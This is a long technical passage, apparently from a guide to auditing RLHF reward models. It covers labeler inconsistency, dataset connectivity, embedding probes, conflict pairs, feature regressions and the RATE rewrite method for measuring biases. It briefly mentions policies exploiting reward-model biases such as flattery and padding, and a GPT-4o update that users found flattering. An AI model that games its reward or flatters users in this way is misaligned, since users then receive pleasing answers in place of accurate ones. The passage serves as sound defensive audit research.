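Labelers may also have no settled view to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies survey research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often correlated weakly. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. In each example below, one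 person in PRISM scored the same reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

| Kind of response | What produces it | Example | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeler has no preference but has to answer | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The labeler forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
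| Measurement artifact | The labeler misunderstands the task or doesn't read carefully | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen labelers |
| Genuine preference | The labeler has a real view, which may still be forming | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated nearly the same prompt twice, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of those 136, 44 were exact repeats. The researchers classified these by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference. All 44 came from the inconsistent cases, so this does not mean that most labels are non-attitudes. Choices between two responses may also be more consistent than scores, because a labeler who becomes stricter can lower both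 scores equally and still prefer the same response.

Inconsistency can also push the labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one labeler rated a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Labelers with above-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did. Removing the inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

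They propose four checks:

- repeat an item later
- reword it without changing its meaning
- reverse the order of the responses
- compare a labeler's answers across items about the same value

The cheapest way to check labelers' consistency is to repeat 5–8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Each labeler needs 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% costs $250. Adding reworded items brings the overhead to 15–25%. A full study, with retests after a week or two and interviews with 10 to 20 labelers, adds at least 50% to the cost of labeling. On a 100-point scale, a difference of more than 30 points between a labeler's two ratings of the same item is a bad sign. When the task is to choose between two responses, a labeler who is guessing will repeat the earlier choice only about half the time.

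A labeler who always picks the longer answer passes the repetition check perfectly. So does one who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive." Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks miss such differences in interpretation. Detecting them requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of labelers.

Planted pairs test more directly whether labelers judged a dimension. The auditor takes 100 correct answers, makes a copy of each with a wrong dose, and mixes the pairs into the labelers' ordinary work. Labelers who can't see the error will pick the correct answer about 50 times, and usually between 40 and 60. A count in that range means the labels probably contain little information about doses. At the same price per label, the test costs $50 plus an expert's time to prepare the pairs. To fix the problem, the auditor can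 ask about each dimension separately and offer a "cannot judge" option, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. The rows where labelers often choose that option need expert labelers.

### Pairs that do not vary the dimension

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labelers express. A dataset can measure preferences only about features that differ between the two responses in a pair. If both responses give the same dose, for example, even an expert can't express a preference about doses.

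Their method represents each response in a pair as a list of numbers (an embedding), subtracts one embedding from the other, and trains a small neural network to break the differences into about 32 recurring features. A language model then describes each feature in words. The method needs no preference labels, so a developer can run it before paying for any.

The way developers generate responses largely determines what the pairs can measure. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled responses from 21 models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and those differed more in content, such as whether they discussed environmental issues. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a similar contrast in structured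 formatting, which was relevant to 71% of comparisons in general data from chatbot arenas, where users vote between two models' answers, but to only 20% in PRISM.

Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers and warn that text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so their method would probably not reveal that a dataset lacks dosage errors. For the rows on facts and danger, an expert should read a random sample of pairs and count how many differ on each. If only 4 of 200 pairs differ in dosage accuracy, a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains roughly 200 that do. Reading 200 pairs at three minutes each takes ten hours.

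Combining datasets can also cancel out a preference. Movva and colleagues found that labelers for HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, preferred responses that deflected unethical requests. Users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals. A reward model trained on both might learn only a weak preference about refusals, even though each group had a strong one.

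### Pairs that do not connect to later responses

Pairs may vary a dimension too little to determine its weight on the responses that a trained policy will write. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity called connectivity. Take two candidate reward functions, f and g, and let Δf and Δg be the score gaps they assign to a pair of responses. Then

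connectivity = the minimum over f and g of (average of (Δf − Δg)² on training pairs) / (average of (Δf − Δg)² on test pairs)

If connectivity is low, two rewards can look almost identical on the training pairs and still disagree widely on the test pairs, so you can't tell from the training data which is right. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of thoroughness and accuracy, which vary independently. In the training pairs, the average squared difference is 1 for thoroughness and 0.01 for accuracy. In the test pairs, it is 1 for both. If two rewards differ only in their weight on accuracy, their average squared disagreement is 100 times smaller on the training pairs than on the test pairs, and connectivity is 0.01. The paper's upper bound on the error in the learned gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it is 100 times as large as it would be at a connectivity of 1.

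Pukdee and colleagues tested the measure on four datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs, using fixed embeddings from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested every reward on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, which a separate reward model had relabeled. The results are averages over five runs. The margin is the size of the score gaps.

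| Training data | Main content | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Safety-related comparisons | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety-related comparisons | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | Reddit answers | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | General instructions | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety datasets despite its smaller margin, which fits the theory that connectivity matters too. UltraFeedback did best with the largest margin and the second-highest connectivity. But four datasets are weak evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The test labels also came from a reward model, so the accuracy figures would not measure any dimension that this model omits.

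Absolute connectivity values are hard to interpret. In theory, connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test set. Estimation error may explain this, because the calculation picks out the worst direction among thousands of embedding dimensions. An auditor should compare only values calculated in the same way against the same test pairs.

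For a reward model, the best test pairs come from a policy trained against a similar reward. Until such a policy exists, best-of-n samples are a reasonable substitute. The check takes one pass through a language model for each response and requires no new labels. A connectivity value far below those of the alternative datasets is a sign of trouble. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Switching to a larger model doesn't fix a poor result, because a more flexible reward model can't have higher connectivity than the linear one it contains. The calculation also identifies the direction that the training pairs cover worst. Reading the test pairs that differ most along that direction may show which blueprint row the training pairs cover poorly.

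### Representations that merge different responses

A reward model trained on good labels for varied pairs can still fail if it represents two different responses in the same way. Reward models usually turn the prompt and response into an embedding and calculate the score from that. If two responses to the same prompt, one with the correct dose and one with an incorrect dose, have the same embedding, they get the same score however many labels the developer buys.

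*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable prediction loss into *embedding loss*, which comes from merging responses that people distinguish, and *agreement cost*, which comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce. A more detailed representation reduces the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost.

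In their example, people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. This happens if one labeler ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. The answers have two yes-or-no features, with values (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. A representation that keeps only the first feature gives A and C the same score, so it predicts an even split between them, although people choose C two times out of three. Keeping both features separates all three answers. But to match these preferences under the Bradley-Terry formula, A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. No set of scores can do this, because score gaps around a loop always add up to zero and these add up to 2.08.

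In this example, the best reward gives all three answers the same score under either representation. Adding the extra feature therefore changes the entire loss from embedding loss to agreement cost without changing the total.

Dong and colleagues found the same tradeoff in simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot replies. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, but this is a weak reason to prefer a coarse representation. A perfectly fitted, unrestricted reward could ignore any added detail, so a higher loss with more detail presumably comes from limits or errors in the fitting. For an auditor worried about omissions, merging responses is the greater danger, because the lost distinction cannot affect the score.

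To check for merging, the auditor can reuse the planted pairs to train a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the correct answer from the altered copy using only the reward model's embeddings. The auditor then tests the probe on drugs left out of its training data. This takes a few hundred pairs and little computing. Accuracy near 50% suggests that the embeddings don't distinguish correct doses from wrong ones, at least in a form that a simple scoring layer could use. High accuracy shows only that the information is available, and the reward may not depend on it. High accuracy can also be misleading if the altered doses share some other feature, such as rounder numbers.

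In a rubric reward, the list of criteria met plays the role of the embedding. Two responses that meet the same criteria get the same score. The auditor can collect such pairs and ask experts which response is better, or whether the two are equal. If the experts consistently prefer one response for the same kind of reason, the rubric is missing a criterion.

Checking for circular preferences takes more labels, because several people must compare every pair within a group of three responses. With 50 groups and ten labelers, this comes to 1,500 comparisons, or $750 at the earlier price. For each group, the auditor converts the vote shares to log-odds and adds the values for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Totals further from zero than sampling error would produce indicate that no single score can fit the votes. If the circular preferences arise because labelers have different priorities, labeling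 each dimension separately may remove them, and the developer can then combine the dimensions using the blueprint's weights.

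## Searching for omitted dimensions

An auditor has to score responses with the finished reward model to find out what it learned, because checks on the labels show only what it could have learned. The auditor first tests the dimensions listed in the blueprint. Dimensions that nobody thought to list are harder to find, and an auditor can start looking for them from experts' objections, the preference data, or the responses of a trained policy.

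### Writing conflict pairs

A conflict pair is two responses to the same prompt, one better on a dimension the reward measures and the other better on a dimension the auditor suspects is missing. In the earlier example of a reward that ranked 85% of pairs correctly, every error was on a conflict pair.

Suppose the auditor suspects that a medical reward responds to thoroughness but not to doses. Building a test item takes five steps:

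1. Choose a real question whose answer depends on a dose.
2. Write a brief, correct answer that an expert would be content to give.
3. Write a thorough version by adding material that is true and useful but that the reader could do without.
4. Copy both answers and change the dose in the same way in each copy.
5. Score all four answers.

The conflict pair is the brief answer with the right dose against the thorough answer with the wrong one. The other two answers help to explain the result, as these invented scores show:

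| | Right dose | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Brief | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The thorough answer with the wrong dose scores 1.3 points higher than the brief, correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 79% of labelers would be expected to choose the dangerous answer. Correcting the dose adds only 0.1 or 0.2 points, while thoroughness adds about 1.5, so the reward responds to doses about ten times too weakly to offset the extra detail. The conflict pair alone could not show whether the reward responds weakly to doses or ignores them.

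The reference policy is the best source of wrong doses, and the auditor can collect them by sampling a few hundred of its answers. Invented errors tend to be cruder, and a reward might penalize a tenfold overdose but not a dose that is right for an adult and wrong for a child. If a language model writes the extra material for the thorough answers, it should also write the brief answers, so that the two don't also differ in style.

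Existing data sometimes contains matched pairs, so no one has to write them. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, looked for prompts that are worded alike but need different answers, such as questions about the primary colors in subtractive and additive color models. A reward model should score each prompt's own answer above the other prompt's answer. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B did so 53.6% of the time across four datasets, barely better than chance, while people did so 82.8% of the time. The models are old, and the human figure comes from 100 items that the researchers judged themselves, but the test still takes little effort and shows whether a reward model's scores depend on what the user asked.

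Shen and colleagues also held the answer fixed and swapped the prompts, and the reward models scored 49.4%. Since scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable, a reward model can fail this test without omitting any dimension.

### Checking the pairs with people

A conflict pair exposes an error only if the answer with the right dose is better overall. Experts should therefore judge each pair without seeing the reward model's scores.

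*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a usable protocol. Its 16 annotators first judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the answers the researchers had agreed on for at least 80% of them. For each pair after that, they read both long reports in full, in random order, and chose the one that better met the user's need as a whole, with no ties allowed. At least three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided.

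Twenty practice pairs screen annotators only roughly. Someone who guesses has less than a 1% chance of passing, but an annotator who would agree with the researchers 70% of the time passes about one time in four. The majority vote helps more. If each of three annotators is right on 80% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on about 90%.

Annotators of conflict pairs need enough expertise to notice the error. The auditor should also mix these pairs with ordinary ones, because experts who realize that the test is about doses will check doses instead of judging the whole answer. The auditor has to discard pairs on which the experts disagree or prefer the thorough answer despite the error. If this happens with many pairs, the errors may be too mild to matter, or the blueprint may give the dimension too much weight.

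### How many pairs to use

If a reward ignores doses completely, it will rank the thorough answer first in nearly every pair, and 20 pairs are enough to show it. Partial sensitivity takes more. To distinguish a true accuracy of p from chance, the number of pairs needed is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% probability of detecting the difference if it exists. An accuracy of 55% requires 783 pairs, 60% requires 194, and 70% requires 47.

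With 194 pairs, a reward has to rank the better answer first in at least 111 before the auditor can conclude that it does better than chance. This is a low standard, because a reward with 60% accuracy would meet it and still score the dangerous answer higher in 40% of the pairs.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs written from each of 20 prompts contain less information than 200 pairs from 200 prompts. With ten pairs per prompt, if results for the same prompt correlate at 0.2, the auditor needs 2.8 times as many pairs, or about 540. Even with a separate prompt for each pair, someone has to write about 290 pairs to end up with 194 if the experts reject a third. If three experts each spend three minutes on every pair, checking them takes a combined 44 hours for a single dimension. Most auditors will have to reserve this test for the rows of the blueprint where an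 omission would do the most harm.

### Probing the internal representations

Probes require fewer resources and can cover many dimensions at once. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built MRMBench, a test that covers six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They keep the reward model fixed and take the embedding it computes at the end of each response. For each dimension, they train a linear classifier on about 10,000 to 15,000 of these embeddings to predict human labels for the responses, then test it on about 1,000 more. The easy version has two classes, such as correct and incorrect, and the hard version adds a class in between.

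The table shows percentage accuracy for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had the highest average of the 16 models in the main results. The last column gives the best score among the 16.

| Dimension | GPM-LLaMA, easy | GPM-LLaMA, hard | Best of 16, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Helpfulness | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| Correctness | 72.6 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Coherence | 69.9 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
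| Complexity | 91.1 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 63.0 | 66.6 |

No model came first on every dimension. The models were weakest on correctness in the hard version, which fits the worry that reward models represent style and safety better than truth.

An auditor should always compare a probe's accuracy with the share of the most common label, because a probe can score highly by predicting that label every time. On the easy version of complexity, five of the 16 models scored exactly 90.9%, and none scored above 91.1%. Most likely about 91% of the test responses belonged to one class, and the probes had learned little more than to predict that class.

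Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, and trained the same policy against each. On every dimension, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained policy beat its starting point. But more data probably improved all the dimensions together, so these correlations don't show that a poor probe result for correctness predicts a policy that gets facts wrong.

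The larger problem, as with the earlier dose probe, is that the score may not use what the probe detects. Both the score and the probe are weighted sums of the same embedding h:

reward = w · h, probe output = v · h

Suppose h consists of two numbers, thoroughness and accuracy. If the reward weights w are (1, 0) and the probe weights v are (0, 1), the probe measures accuracy perfectly, but the reward doesn't depend on it. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and the score depends on a single direction, so they can contain a lot of information that the score never uses.

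To find out whether the score uses a dimension, the auditor has to change that dimension and score the response again, as with the four answers above. If the score doesn't change when the dose does, a probe can help explain why. If the probe can detect wrong doses, the information is there but the final layer doesn't use it. If the probe fails too, the model has probably lost the information earlier.

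Wang and colleagues propose a way to identify the dimensions behind an individual score. They cluster the embeddings of labeled responses and treat a new response's closeness to, for example, the harmlessness clusters as a sign that its reward relies on harmlessness. But by the same algebra, closeness in the embedding doesn't imply any effect on the score. The distances did help with filtering training data. When the researchers discarded samples that were far from every cluster, the trained policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with about 57% when they discarded nothing and 54% when they discarded the same number at random. Responses far from every cluster may differ in ways that none of the six dimensions describes, so they are a good place to look for a seventh.

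### Regressing scores on labeled features

A regression works directly with the scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had the language model GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. They then fitted

reward = prompt effect + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient β estimates how many points it adds to the reward when the other features stay the same. In a small open reward model, the coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training on HH-RLHF to 2.09 after. A gap of 2.09 points corresponds to an 89% chance that a labeler prefers the harmless response.

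To search for omissions, an auditor can label the blueprint's dimensions in this way and look for coefficients near zero. But inaccurate labels also pull coefficients toward zero. If half the responses have a feature and the labels are wrong 20% of the time, a regression on that feature alone recovers only 60% of its true effect. A regression can also hide an omission. If it leaves out thoroughness, a reward model that rewards only thoroughness will appear to reward accuracy, because the two tend to occur together. A surprisingly low or high coefficient is therefore a reason to write conflict pairs.

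*SEAL* also reports an "alignment resistance" of 26%. This is the share of all pairs in the dataset where the trained reward model gave the higher score to the response that the human had rejected. The paper's abstract could be misread as saying that the figure concerns only pairs where the language model disagreed with the human labels. The 26% is made up of 18% that the reward model had also ranked wrongly before training on the dataset and 8% that it had ranked correctly.

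The reward model was 74% accurate on its own training data. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about as often, so we can't infer much about omissions from that figure. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference on 73% of the dataset. Where it had one, it agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those the reward model had ranked wrongly both times. Revel and colleagues attribute much of this persistent error to noisy labels. Both models may also have missed something the human noticed, and the only way to find out is to read the pairs.

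### Asking experts why they disagree

Reading pairs of answers is also the most direct way to find dimensions that nobody has named. Experts compare the answers without seeing a rubric or the reward model's scores. When an expert prefers the lower-scoring answer, the auditor asks what would have to change in the higher-scoring one for the expert to choose it.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* points out that expert criteria are often tacit and undocumented, which is why asking experts about a particular answer works better than asking them for a list of criteria. The paper infers the criteria from comments experts have already written in the margins of documents. A hospital, for example, might have years of such comments on letters drafted by trainees.

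Suppose experts compare 200 pairs of answers and disagree with the reward model on 50. They should explain their judgments on those 50 and on 50 where they agree with it. If "never asks about kidney disease" comes up in 12 of the disagreements and 2 of the agreements, it is a good candidate for a missing dimension, while a complaint about tone that is equally common in both groups is not. Pairs of high-scoring answers, such as those that best-of-n selects, are the most useful because they resemble what a trained policy will write. Experts should also record vague unease. Before OpenAI released a 2025 update to GPT-4o that users found flattering, some expert testers felt that something about it was slightly off.

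*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a method that asks people which features drove a choice and also draws conclusions from the features they leave out. Someone who prefers a mushroom for its color and shape, for example, may not care about its weight. In an audit, that conclusion would be risky, since an expert who doesn't mention the dose may have found it correct in both answers. Any explanation is only a hypothesis, so each candidate dimension should go through the conflict-pair test before anyone adds it to the blueprint.

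### Extracting features from preference data

Experts can read hundreds of pairs, but a preference dataset may contain hundreds of thousands. Movva and colleagues use a method that finds how paired responses differ, then estimates how each of the 32 or so features changes a response's chance of winning when length stays the same.

In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a response's chance of being preferred by 7 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting, instead of answering directly, lowered it by 14 points. The medical blueprint includes clarifying questions and the right degree of certainty, so a reward model trained on this data might penalize what the developer wants.

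One can audit a finished reward by running this regression twice on the same pairs, first with the experts' choices as the outcome and then with the reward's rankings. A feature that predicts the experts' choices but not the reward's rankings is probably missing from the reward.

The extracted features cover a good part of what drives choices, but not all. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they predicted labels with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, which is about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. In a dataset where annotators had explained their choices in writing, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features the method had detected in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four random features it had not detected.

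The descriptions can also mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. The annotators probably disliked the irrelevance, so an auditor who read only the description would have named the wrong dimension.

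In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) look for written principles instead. A language model proposes principles that could explain individual choices, and the method keeps those that best help a language model reconstruct the original labels. Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking ten features or principles from each on five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 predicted people's choices with statistical significance, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But they were broader, and 21 of them still added information when both sets were in the same regression.

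Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that each label records a choice but not the reason for it. This matters to an auditor because more than one principle may fit the same choices. *Democratic ICAI* uses simulated personas to debate each comparison, which produces several competing reasons for the same choice. Clifford, Amir and colleagues also argue that a flat list of principles is not yet a procedure for making decisions, but an auditor who only wants candidate dimensions doesn't need one.

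### Comparing responses during training

Preference data can't reveal a problem that appears only once a policy starts to optimize the reward. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore look for new criteria during training. For each prompt, they pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The method then merges duplicates and adds about eight criteria to that prompt's rubric before the next update.

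They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Training on human-written rubrics alone gave a win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses to general instructions. Adding criteria drawn from comparisons with an earlier version of the model raised the win rate to 54.0% when that version was the starting model and 55.0% when it was the policy from the previous step. Proposing criteria from single responses gave 48.1%, so most of the benefit came from comparing responses. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2% to at most 38.1%, a gain of about four questions.

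The new criteria often rewarded reproducible reasoning (the most common theme), practical advice, or substance rather than attempts to game the rubric. Some penalized switching languages mid-answer, but o3-mini had been instructed to watch for this, so it did not discover the problem entirely on its own.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm from missing criteria. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, then

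error in the training gradient ≤ (a factor that depends on the policy) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

In the medical blueprint, 35% of the weight is missing. Covering 10 of those 35 percentage points would lower the bound on the error by 29%. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the result supports starting the search with the heaviest rows.

An auditor can run the same comparison once, without changing any training, by pairing best-of-n responses with ordinary ones. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) go further and develop a rubric from a single query with synthetic response pairs. Experts need to review the results of either method. In an example about testing for carbon dioxide with limewater, Rezaei and colleagues treat the statement that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a desirable quality that the rubric fails to reward.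 But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that statement would reward an error.

Comparing two responses also misses whatever they have in common. If neither asks about the patient's other medicines, o3-mini has no difference to report, and its instructions were not to add criteria from its own knowledge. Experts are more likely to notice such a gap if they write their own answer before reading the model's.

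### Deciding when to stop

An auditor can estimate how many omitted dimensions a search has missed, though no search can prove that none are missing. Software engineers make this kind of estimate for defects in code inspections using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Two reviewers search independently, and the overlap between their lists indicates how thorough they were.

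Suppose one reviewer lists 12 omissions and another lists 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the omissions, the total is 12 / 0.6, or 20. In general,

estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 omissions, which leaves about 4 of the estimated 20 unfound. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from 16 to about 25 because of chance alone. The estimate also depends on which entries count as the same omission, since an overlap of 5 would give a total of 24 and an overlap of 7 would give about 17.

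The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every omission is equally easy to find. Shared blind spots violate these assumptions and make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 30 omissions, but neither reviewer can see 10 of them, perhaps because both are hospital doctors who never see whether patients can afford a medicine. If the reviewers find 60% and 50% of the other 20, their lists will still contain 12 and 10 entries with 6 in common. The estimate is still 20, but 14 omissions remain unfound instead of the 4 it implies. The estimate would also be 20 if 100 omissions were invisible to both reviewers.

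Omissions that are merely hard to find have a similar effect. Suppose that 10 of the 30 are obvious, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each one, while the other 20 are subtle, with a 15% chance each. Each reviewer then lists 12 on average, and about 8.6 appear on both lists. The estimated total is about 17, which suggests that the search is nearly complete when the reviewers have together found only about half of the 30.

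Two language models from the same developer probably share many blind spots, and so do two experts with the same training. Shared blind spots make the reviewers' lists overlap more, so the estimate comes out too low. When reviewers look for different things, their lists overlap less and the estimate comes out too high, which is the safer error for an audit.

A third reviewer with a different background, such as a pharmacist or a patient, can check the estimate. If there are about 20 omissions and the first two reviewers found 16, then about 8 of every 10 that the pharmacist lists should already be known. If only 4 of 10 are, the formula gives 16 × 10 / 4 = 40, and the search should continue. A clumsy phrase and a fatal drug interaction each count as one omission, so the decision to stop should also depend on severity. A reasonable rule is to stop when two new reviewers in a row, each with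 a different background, find nothing new that could seriously harm a user.

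## Measuring what the reward responds to but should not

A reward model can respond to every row of the blueprint and still give extra points for headings, flattery or particular words. Training exploits this kind of irrelevant easiness fastest, so an auditor needs to know how many points each attribute adds. The auditor can measure this by changing only that attribute and scoring the response again, but it is hard to change one attribute without changing anything else in the response.

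### Why a correlation misleads

Comparing the average score of responses that have the attribute with the average score of those that don't can misstate the attribute's effect on the reward, because the two groups may also differ in quality. Suppose a reward gives 2 points for a correct answer and none for length. If 80% of the long answers in the audit set are correct and 50% of the short ones are, long answers average 1.6 points and short ones 1.0. The 0.6-point difference looks like a length bias but comes entirely from correctness. The comparison can also hide a real bias. If the percentages are reversed and the reward adds 0.6 points to long answers, both groups average 1.6.

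In real responses, length is correlated with other attributes, including comprehensiveness, hedging, flattery and padding (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). A regression can separate their effects only if someone has labeled all of them, whereas rewriting the response doesn't require a complete list.

### Rewriting a response twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of an attribute as the average change in reward when a response gains that attribute and nothing else changes. The paper uses GPT-4o to rewrite responses, with instructions such as "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change nothing else." GPT-4o makes the requested change well, but it also corrects typos and tidies formatting whatever the instruction, so comparing the original with the rewrite also measures the effect of those corrections on the reward.

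Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time, back to its original state, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Both have been through GPT-4o, so both are tidy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Label each response as having the attribute (1) or lacking it (0).
2. Ask the language model to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to switch the attribute back in the rewritten version.
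4. Score both rewrites, subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, and average over all responses.

If y → 0 means "y rewritten to lack the attribute", the estimate for a single response is

r(y → 0 → 1) − r(y → 0) if y has the attribute

r(y → 1) − r(y → 1 → 0) if y lacks it

Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words in the reviews that did, which made vowels look bad. These are the scores of two of the reviews:

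| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| With typos | −7.6 (vowel) | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| Without typos | −5.2 (consonant) | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

Comparing the originals suggests that a vowel lowers the reward by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for one review and 0 for the other, an average of −1.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. Over the whole dataset, the estimates from the first two methods moved further from zero as typos increased, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

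The correction matters for real attributes too. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The average bonus for length is 0.019 when estimated from one rewrite per answer, but 0.002 with RATE. Some of the originals were sloppy posts that GPT-4o cleaned up while lengthening them, so most of the apparent bonus was probably for the cleaning. Eight answers prove little, but in larger experiments on several leading reward models, RATE also gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the simple comparison of averages. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of how people measured it. One reward model built to fix another's length bias had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalize complexity.

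RATE assumes that the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the attribute is present. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model that lengthens an answer may add headings or a useful warning that it would not add while shortening one. RATE's estimate of the effect of length then includes the value of these additions. The rewrite instruction therefore defines what the auditor is measuring. "Make this longer by restating points already made" isolates padding much better than "make this longer."

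Some attributes don't suit every response. When GPT-4o had to rewrite neutral questions about folding clothes to have negative sentiment, it produced phrases like "annoyingly the same size". An auditor should read a few dozen rewrites before trusting the average. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost about $60, so an auditor can afford to fix the instruction and repeat the process.

The effect of adding an attribute to responses that lack it can also differ from the effect of removing it from responses that have it, and RATE can estimate the two separately. I expect the effect of adding it to matter more for an audit, because a policy that rarely uses headings, for example, can gain reward from them only by adding them.

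### Deciding whether an effect is a flaw

RATE can show that a reward responds to an attribute, but not whether it should. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore also showed RATE's pairs to people. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 pairs for each attribute, and three people judged each pair. They then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

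The preference models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked the lists about as much, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. These results suggest that jargon is a bigger concern for developers than lists.

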